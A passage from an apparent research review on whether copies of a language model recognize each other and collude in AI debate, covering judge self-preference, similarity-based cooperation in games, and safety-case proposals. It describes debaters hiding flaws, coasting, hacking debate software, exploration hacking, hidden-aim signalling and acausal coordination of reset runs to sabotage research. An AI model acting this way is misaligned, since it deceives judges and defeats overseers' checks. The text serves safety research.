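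In the reverse case, the judge's original answer was right and a weaker model wrote the explanation for it. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 still chose that answer more than half the time. A judge's belief that an answer is right can therefore outweigh both a familiar style and a better argument.

### Can belief and style explain everything?

The main alternative to the recognition hypothesis is that a judge prefers certain styles and conclusions, which its own text happens to have. When asked which text it wrote, the judge would then pick the one it prefers, and it would treat anyone's text with those features the same way.

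*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor models trained on data the judges generated, even though they recognize those models' text no better than chance. A separate classifier could identify the text accurately, so the text contained clues to its origin that the judges weren't reporting.

Familiarity could also lead a model to favor its own text without recognizing it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this preference would look like self-preference.

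Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference, using nine judges that checked whether outputs met specific requirements. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate for other model families' failed outputs. A ratio above 1 means the judge was more lenient with its own outputs. Among only the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for health advice and 0.94 for following instructions. Familiarity may be enough to explain the results on instructions, but it doesn't explain those on code.

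They also asked each judge which outputs it had written. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it claimed and 0.72 for those it did not. The recognition hypothesis predicts this pattern for individual texts. But a judge that mistakes a broken program for a working one may both pass it and claim it, so the result could have the same cause as the rise in recognition after paraphrasing. The difference was much smaller on health advice (1.01 and 0.78) and on instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

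Judges' beliefs about the right answer can't explain every result either. Replacing two words in an answer with synonyms doesn't change its conclusion, yet it made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. A preference for certain wording could explain that result, but not the effect of labels, because the judges in Chae and colleagues' study scored the same selection differently depending on who it was attributed to.

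The evidence therefore best supports the second half of the hypothesis, that a judge will often score a text higher if it identifies the text as its own. There is weaker evidence that judges make this identification during ordinary grading, when nobody mentions authorship. A direct test would change whether a judge identifies a text as its own while keeping the words and labels the same, perhaps with a steering vector like the one for authorship in Llama 3, and then measure the score it gives.

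The difference between style and belief matters in debate because the debaters have to defend opposite answers. A debater can't use shared beliefs to recognize that its opponent is a copy, since any opponent will argue against it.

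## What a debater could gain from knowing its opponent is a copy

Recognizing a copy affects a debate only if it changes how the debater argues. Whether the debater has a reason to argue differently depends mostly on how developers reward it and partly on how it reasons about another instance of itself.

### When only winning pays

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's payoff is u and the other's is −u.

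Two debaters in such a game can't make a deal that benefits both, even if they are copies of each other. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the scores add up to zero whether the debaters attack each other's mistakes or both keep quiet about them. Any agreement that raised one side's expected score would lower the other's by the same amount, and the side that lost out would do better by breaking it.

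The protection disappears if the rewards stop being zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey give the example of developers who reward both debaters when both answers seem good, or penalize both when the debate is inconclusive. Each debater then gains by not exposing the other. Suppose both get a reward of 0.5 when the judge sees no flaw in either answer. Each would average 0 by competing and get 0.5 if both stayed silent, but then the judge would never hear about the flaws.

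A very capable debater might change the rewards. Irving and colleagues describe one that hacks the software running the debate so that both sides win forever. They argue that the opponent could win by reporting the attempt. But an opponent that stayed silent would win every debate from then on, rather than just the one it could win by reporting.

Some researchers want to drop the zero-sum rule for other reasons. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) found that competing debaters sometimes misrepresented the task, sounded overconfident or repeated each other almost word for word. It proposes a protocol in which both debaters share the goal of reducing uncertainty about the right answer.

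The theory behind that protocol assumes the debaters seek the truth. Developers training debaters this way on questions they couldn't answer themselves would have to reward something they can observe, such as the judge's confidence. Two copies could work together to raise that confidence without being right.

### Reasoning about a copy's choice

A debater also has to predict what its opponent will do, and two theories of rational choice disagree about how to do this when the opponent is a copy. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, so it treats the copy's decision as fixed because the copy decides for itself. Evidential decision theory has the agent also consider what its choice is evidence of. If two copies nearly always decide alike, one copy's decision to hold back is evidence that the other is holding back too.

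*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between causal and evidential reasoning with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting earns it one more point whatever the other player does. An evidential reasoner facing an exact copy compares only the outcomes in which both players make the same choice, so it cooperates to get 2 points instead of 1.

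People still disagree about which theory is right, and Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle the question. They offer a theory of how language models behave, and the models they tested varied widely in their responses to information about similarity.

Their theory adds one number, b, to ordinary game theory. Both players currently follow a strategy s, and one of them considers switching to another strategy, s′. The usual assumption is that the other player stays with s. Kundu and colleagues assume instead that the other player also switches with probability b. If u(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, then s is a similarity equilibrium when no switch pays:

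u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

When b is 0, this is the standard Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When b is 1, the players always change strategy together, so the only stable strategies are the ones that score highest when both players follow them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that switches from cooperating to defecting expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 points, or 3 − 2b. If b is above 0.5, this is less than the 2 points it gets by cooperating, so cooperation becomes stable.

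Copies could have a high b, changing strategy together, even if they write in different styles. Models with similar styles might still decide independently. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are rare in practice because they need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. Two debaters told to defend opposite answers have different prompts, so they aren't exact copies by this definition.

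### Exact copies in a zero-sum debate

Suppose first that both debaters have the same options and are rewarded only for winning. If they follow the same strategy, each has an expected payoff of zero, whatever the strategy is. For exact copies (b = 1), the condition above becomes 0 ≥ 0, so any shared strategy is an equilibrium, whether the copies attack each other's every mistake or say nothing relevant to the question.

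An evidential reasoner facing an exact copy has no motive to attack. If it searches harder for its opponent's mistakes, it expects the opponent to do the same, so its expected reward stays at zero. It has no motive to collude either, since its expected reward is also zero if both hold back.

Any doubt about the copy's choice brings the motive to attack back. When b is below 1, the condition becomes:

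(1 − b) × u(s′, s) ≤ 0

Dividing by 1 − b leaves the ordinary Nash condition, so a better argument is still worth making, but similarity reduces how much it gains. An objection that would gain 0.6 against an opponent that doesn't change its strategy gains 0.06 when b is 0.9, and a small disadvantage to raising it could cancel that.

### When arguing well has a cost

Here is an invented example, with payoffs measured as the chance of winning. A debater can try hard or coast. Trying hard beats coasting 80% of the time, and equal effort gives each side a 50% chance. Trying hard also costs 0.03, perhaps because developers penalize long speeches. The debater's payoffs are:

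| | Copy tries hard | Copy coasts |
|---|---|---|
| Debater tries hard | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Debater coasts | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The penalty for effort makes this a prisoner's dilemma, because each copy gets 0.50 if both coast and 0.47 if both try hard. A causal reasoner would still try hard, since it gains 0.27 by doing so whatever the other copy does.

For an evidential reasoner, the result depends on b. If both are trying hard, staying with that strategy yields 0.47. Switching to coasting yields 0.5 if the copy switches too and 0.2 if it doesn't:

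b × 0.5 + (1 − b) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.3b

This exceeds 0.47 once b is above 0.9, so trying hard is no longer stable. Kundu and colleagues derive a formula for two-player games with two options that gives the same threshold, above which coasting is the only stable choice. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of what effort subtracts from the payoff (0.03) to the advantage it brings (0.3). If effort subtracted 0.15, copies would start coasting at a b of 0.5, and if it subtracted nothing, they would never have a reason to coast.

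The judge would no longer hear the best objections, but win rates wouldn't show this, because each copy would still win half its debates.

### Debaters with opposite answers

Real debates are less symmetric than this example. Kovařík and Carey show that the stage in which the debaters choose their answers is symmetric if the speaking order is random, but the arguments that follow are not. If the question is whether ten conditions all hold, and they do, the honest debater has to demonstrate all ten, while the dishonest one only has to avoid helping. Because their tasks differ, it is unclear what it would mean for both debaters to switch to the same strategy.

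Their interests can also diverge. Suppose the honest debater wins 70% of the time when both try hard and 50% when both coast, and trying hard again lowers a debater's payoff by 0.03. If both start coasting, the honest debater's payoff falls from 0.67 to 0.5, while the dishonest one's rises from 0.27 to 0.5. The honest debater would therefore refuse to coast even if it were certain that the copy would match its choice.

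The average payoff across the two sides still rises from 0.47 to 0.5. A model that chose one rule for all its debates before learning which side it would defend could therefore gain by coasting, even though half of its copies would lose.

### Collusion with and without recognition

Holding back makes sense for a debater only if it expects its opponent to do the same, so recognizing a copy could make mutual restraint more likely. Trading wins also depends on recognition, because a debater that loses today in return for a win tomorrow needs some reason to believe that its opponent will keep the deal.

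Two copies gain nothing by agreeing to take turns winning zero-sum debates. If two debates are worth one point each, taking turns gives each copy one point, and competing gives each the same on average. Irving and colleagues considered debaters that carry information from one debate to the next, and argued that this doesn't change optimal play because a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately.

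Trading wins could benefit both copies if they gain from saving effort, or if a debate matters more to one side than to the other. The copies wouldn't need to remember each other, because both could follow a rule such as letting the side with the first-listed answer win. But each would have to expect its opponent to know the rule and follow it.

Two copies that already want the same verdict can work toward it without recognizing each other. If a model wants the judge to approve an unsafe program, whichever side it has to argue, the copy defending the program argues as usual and the copy criticizing it leaves out the most serious flaw. Leaving out the flaw helps the defender whether or not it is a copy. Removing self-recognition wouldn't prevent this, though using a different model as the critic might.

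Kovařík and Carey suggest holding a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly. If copies of the same model conduct that debate too, they may again prefer the same verdict.

Collusion could also involve the judge, since developers often train a model to imitate human judges because people can't judge every debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, warn that such a model might deliberately misrepresent what people would decide, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. They hope to rule this out by testing whether the judge can deceive, but leave open whether such tests would work on a sufficiently capable judge.

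### How training on wins discourages throwing a debate

A debater that loses on purpose gives up reward, and training makes unrewarded behavior less common. Suppose the critic of the unsafe program mentions the flaw in one debate out of ten, and wins 80% of those debates but only 20% of the others. Training will make it mention the flaw more often. In self-play both debaters share the same weights, so this training changes every copy.

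Training also discourages mutual restraint. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a debater's speeches according to how well they did against the speeches its opponent made, which resembles causal reasoning. If both copies in the worked example are coasting and one happens to try hard, its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.77, and training reinforces trying hard. Coasting should therefore be hard to sustain during training unless effort subtracts more from the payoff than the 0.3 it adds to the chance of winning.

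All of this assumes that the debater makes the winning argument at least occasionally, because training can't reinforce an argument that never appears. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that withhold good counterarguments because they don't want humans to know about them.

Buhl and colleagues propose several ways to detect exploration hacking, though none is ready to use. One is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. But an opponent that starts out as a copy may avoid the same arguments even after more training. Another proposal avoids this problem by sampling many arguments from a separate, trusted model to estimate how much reward the debater is missing. Buhl and colleagues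 expect that reliable guarantees will need new methods for examining a model's internals.

### How a debater could tell

A debater could collect evidence from its opponent's speeches. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that the opponent is a copy, and each speech is 1.5 times as likely to come from a copy as from another model. If three speeches provide independent evidence, the odds become

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 1

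or about 77%. Reaching 95% would take eight such speeches. But speeches by one author tend to share the same habits, so they are rarely independent. If all three contain the same telltale phrase, they may be worth little more than one speech, which would raise the debater's confidence only to 60%.

A debater might also become nearly certain from the speeches that its opponent comes from the same lab, yet remain unsure whether the opponent is a copy. When Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell which model had written a text, the best ones could usually name the lab but rarely the exact model.

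A debater could know that its opponent is a copy without reading its arguments. Published descriptions of debate, such as Hubinger's, say that a model trains against a copy of itself, and the debater could have learned this from its training data. In Hubinger's version, each debater can also question earlier versions of its opponent and inspect their internals. If both debaters could read each other's activations, as Irving and colleagues suggest, they would have even more direct evidence that they are copies.

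Some protocols leave little text to recognize. In prover-estimator debate, the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, the prover breaks an argument into smaller claims and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. A list of probabilities shows little style, so the prover would have to rely on what it knows about the setup to tell that its opponent is a copy.

This background knowledge could determine whether a debater gains by coasting in the worked example. Suppose a copy would change strategy along with the debater 95% of the time, and another model 20% of the time. A debater that is 77% sure it faces a copy then has a b of about 0.78, below the threshold of 0.9. If it knows that nine debates in ten are between copies, the same three speeches make it 97% sure, and b rises to about 0.93. It would then gain by coasting if it reasons evidentially.

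### Simulating the opponent

A copy can benefit from recognizing its opponent without cooperating with it. Davidson and colleagues imagine two copies of the same lawyer representing opposite sides of a case. The copies are identical except that each knows only its own client's secrets. A copy that recognizes this can simulate how the other will respond, or try to work out the other client's secrets from what the other copy has said. It might also start favoring the other copy's actions without telling its own client.

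A debater that knows its opponent is a copy could work out how it would defend the other answer itself, and prepare a reply. This could help the judge, because the debater would address the strongest objection sooner. Debaters usually have fewer secrets than opposing lawyers do, since both see the same question, but the risk of exposing private information is greater when each side has its own documents.

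Simulating its opponent could also help a dishonest debater choose misleading arguments. If it can't find the flaw in an argument itself, a copy probably can't either. It could therefore pick arguments that exploit their shared blind spots, though it would be less sure this would work against an unfamiliar model. A zero-sum reward doesn't protect against this tactic because it requires no collusion.

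A related problem can arise even if the opponent isn't a copy. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it with the available computing power. They hope prover-estimator debate will make such arguments a losing strategy. Their case still depends on the assumption that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer.

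### Hidden aims that don't cost a debater the win

Even a debater that always tries to win can often choose between several winning arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that the debater can use this freedom to pursue a hidden aim. In the paper's example, a debater could correctly argue that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about.

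Their proof uses a more abstract debate about a long computation. One debater estimates the probability of each step's result, and a cross-examiner can dispute any estimate. The verifier then checks only the disputed one. To reveal a hidden fact, the debater shifts every estimate slightly up or down by an amount Δ. If Δ is small enough, its chance of winning against an honest cross-examiner barely changes. Meanwhile, the information that the verifier receives grows at least in proportion to

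Δ² × T

where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

The main theorem requires these shifts to be tiny, with Δ below 1/2,400 even for the least sensitive computations it covers. The result leaves out constant factors, but with shifts that small, the hidden signal would probably need millions of steps to become strong. The proof shows that honest answers don't rule out hidden aims, but not that an ordinary debate of a few speeches leaks much information this way.

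Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets the cross-examiner challenge a steady drift across many estimates. Under this rule, a debater that shifts its estimates by more than a certain amount wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater wins at least 60% of debates in which its claim is true. Smaller shifts can still go unnoticed, and catching more of them requires the verifier to check a longer series of estimates, which takes more work.

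The proof assumes an honest cross-examiner, so it doesn't cover collusion. A cross-examiner that shared the hidden aim would have no reason to challenge the drift. Two copies might also use small choices like these to signal to each other, though Holland and colleagues measured only what reaches the verifier.

### Copies in the safety case

Buhl and colleagues address copies more directly. They outline a safety case for an AI research assistant, meaning a structured argument that the assistant is safe to use in a particular setting. Developers train one model to play both sides of the debate. The argument requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain much by changing its policy, the rule it follows across all debates.

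This is the ordinary Nash test, with b equal to 0, because it holds the other debater's policy fixed. Mutual coasting in the worked example would fail the test, since either copy could gain by trying hard alone. So if training reached this equilibrium, the copies would not hold back in this way, even if they recognized each other. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques can't establish that training reaches it, mainly because of exploration hacking.

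They mention that copies might coordinate later, when the trained assistant is doing research. Developers reset the assistant after each run, and further training keeps its error rate low enough that no single run contains enough bad actions to sabotage the research. If sabotage took 20 bad actions and each run could include at most five, one run could not sabotage the research, but four runs working together might.

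Buhl and colleagues warn that runs of the same system may be able to coordinate without communicating ("acausally"), because each can predict that the others will reason as it does. Resetting the assistant erases its memory of earlier runs, but the next run uses the same model and may reach the same decision.

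## Games in which models are told they face themselves

A debater's reason to hold back against a copy depends on how it thinks about another instance of itself. Philosophers disagree about how to reason about a copy, but how language models do so is an empirical question, which researchers have studied with simple games. They tell a model that the other player is the same model, or one that makes decisions in a similar way, and see whether the model cooperates more. In most of these games, both players do better if both cooperate. A strict win-or-lose debate offers no such joint gain, so the games can show how models treat a copy when cooperation benefits both players, but not whether two debaters would collude.

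Models also differ in how much they cooperate when they know nothing about the other player. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven providers played 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A model's provider predicted how much it cooperated. Cooperation between copies is therefore weak evidence that facing a copy matters, unless the same model cooperates less with an unidentified opponent.

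### A public goods game

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, made that comparison with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. In their game, each player gets 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chooses how many to put into a shared pot. The pot then grows by 60%, and the players split it evenly. With two players, one that contributes C points to a total of T earns

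(10 − C) + 1.6 × T / 2

Suppose one player contributes 8 points and the other contributes 2. The 10 points in the pot become 16, and each player gets 8 back. The first ends the round with 2 + 8 = 10 points and the second with 8 + 8 = 16.

Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so in a single round a causal reasoner keeps everything. But two players earn 16 points each if both contribute everything, compared with 10 if both keep everything. If the other player matches a change in contribution with probability b, the expected return on each point is 0.8 + 0.8b, so contributing raises a player's expected score when b is above 0.25. Over 20 rounds, even a causal reasoner has a reason to contribute, because doing so may encourage the other player to do the same.

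The prompt told each model that it would play either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. It also told the model to prioritize collective welfare, told it to prioritize its own payoff, or gave no instruction beyond the rules. In the first two studies, the models that read their own name were misinformed, because GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 always played Qwen3. There were 100 games for each combination of prompts.

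In the first study, models with the collective prompt mostly contributed less when told they faced themselves, and models with the selfish prompt mostly contributed more. Llama 4 didn't follow this pattern consistently. The other three models' contributions already differed by two to three points in the first round, before either player had seen the other's move, so the prompt must have caused at least that part of the difference.

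Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. They also stopped restating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and stopped asking for the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes reacted to the repetition, complaining in one game about its "SEVENTH reminder". This table shows how much average contributions changed when the prompt named the model itself, for pairs in which both players had the same instructions:

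| Model | Collective, first study | Collective, reworded | Selfish, first study | Selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

Across all 36 combinations of model and prompts, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and its direction reversed in 14 of them. A selfish Claude Sonnet 4 playing a collective GPT-4o had contributed 3.9 points more when told it faced itself, but contributed 0.3 points less with the new prompts. Long and Teplica call the effect "slightly less pronounced", which understates the drop. They changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning all at once, so the results can't show which mattered most.

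Neither study included a prompt that named a different model as the opponent. Telling GPT-4o that it will play GPT-4o identifies the opponent as a particular well-known model and, if GPT-4o recognizes its own name, as the same model. Naming Claude instead might have changed GPT-4o's contributions just as much. The models' written reasoning doesn't help much to settle this, because it rarely mentioned playing against themselves, though some of it mentioned that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities.

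In the third study, the models actually played copies of themselves. Four instances of one model played together with the same instructions, in 50 games where the prompt named the model and 50 where it didn't. With the collective prompt, naming the model now raised contributions, by up to nearly 2.5 points a round for Claude Sonnet 4 and up to 1.5 for Llama 4. With the selfish prompt, naming the model led Qwen3 to contribute up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 to contribute less. GPT-4o's contributions didn't change significantly with any prompt.

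The reversal for collective models doesn't mean they could tell the claim was now true. All the games in this study were between copies, whether or not the models were told, and the number of players had also changed from two to four. Together, the three studies show that telling a model that it is playing itself can change how it plays, but the direction of the change depends on prompt details that should be irrelevant.

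### Similarity scores in the prisoner's dilemma

Kundu and colleagues left out names and told models how similar the other player was. They used the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The game had a single round, so cooperating could not encourage the other player to cooperate later.

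The prompt gave a similarity score from 0 to 100% and explained that it measured how alike the two players reason about the same strategic problem. It added that each player was trying to maximize its own points and that the other player could see the score too. Nine models made ten decisions at each score. Without any mention of similarity, all of them except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, they responded in four different ways:

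| Models | Cooperation as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from none to full, becoming full at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, with a slow rise |

If the score is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperation should become the better choice at 50%, so the six models that switched were slightly cautious. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok switched gradually over several scores. Gemini's switch became much sharper at a higher reasoning setting, as the calculation predicts.

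A small change in wording affected some models a lot. When the prompt gave the percentage of difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku never cooperated, but Gemini played much as before. Adding a third player also made cooperation harder. In a three-player public goods game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upward. This may be partly because two other players, each with an independent 50% chance of matching a choice, will both match it only 25% of the time.

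Low similarity scores can also discourage cooperation. In a stag hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but either can take a smaller, safe reward by hunting a hare alone. Models often chose the stag when they had no information about similarity, but they chose it less often when given a low score.

### The reasons models gave

Kundu and colleagues had another model check the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing their own payoff was important to every model in every scenario, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, models more often argued that similar players would reach the same decision, and in some conditions this argument appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. The models that cooperated therefore seem to have done so mainly because they expected to earn more, not out of concern for a copy.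 Written reasoning can leave out what caused a choice, but this explanation fits how the models responded when the payoffs changed.

Perfect similarity could also be a reason to defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued that defecting pays more whatever the other player does, that a player who reasons the same way will notice this too, and that both will therefore defect. Claude Haiku gave the same argument at 100%. At 80%, it sometimes calculated expected payoffs instead:

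cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

This assumes that a player who doesn't match Haiku's choice will do the opposite. Most models assumed that such a player would defect whatever Haiku chose, which lowers the payoff for defecting to 1 and makes cooperation look even better.

The prompt's wording may have caused Claude Haiku's cooperation to collapse at scores above 80%. Haiku may have treated a score of 80% as a reason to calculate odds, but associated 100% with the textbook case of two identical rational players, who both defect. When the prompt specified which test the score came from, Haiku instead cooperated at high rates from 60% upward.

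### Meaningless scores and generous ratings

A score should matter only if it helps predict how the other player will decide. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models took this into account by attributing the score to one of ten sources. Seven were published tests, on subjects ranging from decision theory to everyday interests such as driving a bus. The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated, even though the prompt told them to think hard about its importance.

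Two of the sources were pure chance. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each player, and the score was how often the results matched. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated more when this score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognized it as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. A line about the opponent in a debater's prompt could therefore affect the debater even if the line is uninformative.

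The researchers also had five models produce the similarity scores themselves. Each model read another model's answers and reasoning on four tests and, without seeing its own answers, estimated how similar the two models were. These estimates were high, and they depended more on which model was judging than on which model it was judging. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the estimates were far above the rate at which the models' answers actually agreed. Estimates dropped when the models saw only the answers, especially on a personality test.

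The models then played the prisoner's dilemma using these scores. They earned an average of 1.02 points, which means almost complete mutual defection, when the scores were based on actual agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, and 1.62 when the scores were their own estimates from the same test.

This matters for a proposed safeguard in debate, replacing one of the copies with a different model. A debater reads its opponent's reasoning in every speech, and if it finds most models' reasoning similar to its own, it may expect a different model to decide as it does. But debaters defend opposite answers, which could make their reasoning look less alike than it did in these tests.

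### Shared identity or shared reasoning

*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separates being the same model from deciding the same way, two things that usually go together. The study covered seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. When told that a stranger would reach the same conclusion as they did, the models cooperated with it as much as with another instance of themselves. Their apparent special treatment of copies came from expecting a copy to make the same choice.

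If this holds in debate, removing a model's ability to recognize its own text would remove only one reason to cooperate. The debater could still expect its opponent to make the same choice because it had read about the setup, or because the opponent's arguments seemed to follow its own reasoning. A debater might also recognize a copy and still expect it to behave differently, since the copy has been told to defend the other answer.

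Za and colleagues also found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Kundu and colleagues' experiment makes this less surprising, because it showed arguments that a model could call rational both for cooperating and for defecting with a similar player.

Models can also infer similarity without being given a score or a name. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), models that planned their moves settled consistently into stable cooperation in social dilemmas, where standard game theory predicts mutual defection. According to Kundu and colleagues, the players saw either the full history of their games with each other or how each had played against the same preset opponents.

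Meulemans and colleagues explain the result with a model of an agent that is uncertain about how it makes decisions. The agent predicts its own future actions along with everything else. If the other player has behaved as the agent would have, the agent's own inclination to cooperate is evidence that the other player will cooperate too. This resembles evidential reasoning with a known similarity score, except that the agent infers the similarity from past behavior.

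Debaters also build a shared history as they exchange speeches, and training could give them many debates with the same opponent. But moves in a simple game show directly whether a player cooperated or defected, while speeches don't label such choices. A debater would first have to work out whether its opponent left an argument out on purpose or never thought of it.

### When there is less to gain

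The size of the joint gain strongly affected how similar the models had to be before they cooperated. Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 3 or 10 made no real difference. But when Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10, without increasing what a player gives up by cooperating, the similarity above which cooperating should earn more than defecting fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%, while GPT 5.4 mini still always defected.

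In a strict debate, the debaters are rewarded only for winning and have no joint gain, so the main reason these models gave for cooperating doesn't apply. If effort carries a small penalty, as in the earlier example of two copies that can coast, both gain 0.03 by coasting, but coasting is the better choice only when the copy is more than 90% likely to follow. None of the prisoner's dilemmas that Kundu and colleagues tested required more than 50%. Models that were cautious at 50% might never coast for a gain of 0.03, or they might treat any high score as a reason to cooperate without doing the calculation.

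The games also required less reasoning than a debate would, because the prompt listed two possible actions and the exact points for each outcome. A debater would have to notice by itself that holding back was possible, estimate what it was worth, and guess that its opponent had made the same estimate. Kundu and colleagues warn, however, that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and the judge would be the third party in a debate whose rules accidentally reward restraint.

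### Decision theory and training

Models' stated views on decision theory suggest that more capable models are more open to cooperating with copies. The main test is DTBench, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Epoch AI says it has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's decision is informative about what similar agents will do. Of these, 407 have correct answers and 130 ask which choice or theory the model favors. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favorably.

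*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that when asked which decision theory is correct, the recent models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose a third one, functional decision theory, 100 times out of 100. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every system that runs the same decision procedure, so the theory also recommends cooperating with an exact copy. However, a model may not act on the theory it names, and GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity.

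Training can also change these views. The experiment with Kimi K2.6 used reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas between instances of the same model. Kimi K2.6 was one of the six models that had switched to full cooperation in the study by Kundu and colleagues. In one of the dilemmas, two market stalls choose whether to hold or cut their prices. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both cut, each gets 0. If only one cuts, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

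For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each one by how it would do on average against the others. Suppose 90% of a large group of answers hold the price. Holding the price then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and slashing it scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training reinforces slashing, even though the group would do worse if every answer slashed. The comparison treats the other answers as fixed, as causal decision theory does.

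After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from evidential to causal, and two changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it said yes in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with none before training.

Self-play training for debate rewards speeches in a similar way, so it could also shift models toward causal decision theory. The effect may be much weaker in debate, which doesn't present a clear choice between cooperating and defecting. The researchers expect the pressure toward causal reasoning to be weaker and noisier in more general settings with several agents, and say other training might easily override it.

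## Debates in which models know who is speaking

Debaters competing for one win may respond differently from players in a prisoner's dilemma when they learn who they face. Two studies from 2025 changed what models in a debate knew about the other speaker. The models competed in one study and cooperated in the other.

### Betting against a copy

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate six policy motions, such as whether to cap any one shareholder's votes in a large social media platform at 15%. Both sides wrote an opening speech at the same time, then a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, every model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory and wrote its reasons.

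In 60 debates, the two sides were different models. In another 60, each model debated itself, and the prompt described the opponent as "without question another copy of yourself" with the same competence. Further versions changed the description or added to it. These are the average bets:

| Opponent and prompt | Opening bet | Closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy, described as an equally competent copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
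| The same, plus a statement that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| A copy, described only as a highly skilled debater | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| A copy, plus an instruction to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so the average bet should be 50% even if one side of a motion is easier to defend. By the end of the debates between copies, the two bets added up to about 150% on average. In 35% of those debates, both sides bet more than 75%. People are overconfident too, and in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances at 65% on average.

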